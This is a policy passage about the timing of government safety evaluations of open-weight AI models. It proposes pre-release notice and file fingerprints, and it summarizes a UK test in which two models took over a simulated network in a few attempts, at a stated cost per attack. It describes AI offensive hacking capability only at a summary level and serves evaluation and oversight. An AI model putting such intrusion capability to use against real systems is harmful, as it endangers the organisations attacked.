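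Governments have so far published test results only after people could download the models. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the release. Its assessment of GLM-5.3 came about three weeks after Z.ai published the weights, and Japan's came about nine weeks after. A 72-hour deadline would help only if institutes prepared their tests in advance and labelled the first results as provisional. If Japan's institute had published its first score for GLM-5.3, companies might have concluded that the model was harmless.

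Restricting closed models gives governments some time to prepare. In June 2026 the United States put export controls on Claude Mythos 5. In December UK AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, matched Mythos 5 on two new simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi took over the easier network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. Neither model got into Zero Energy, the harder network, and neither network had active defenders, so a well-protected company may be safe from both models for now.

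Developers of open-weight models should at least give governments 30 days' notice of publication, the results of tests on altered copies, and the fingerprint of the file they will publish. Foreign institutes could then warn software makers before the release and confirm afterwards that the published model is the one the developer tested. If a developer refuses, the institutes will have to download the model on the same day as everyone else, so they should keep a test setup ready.
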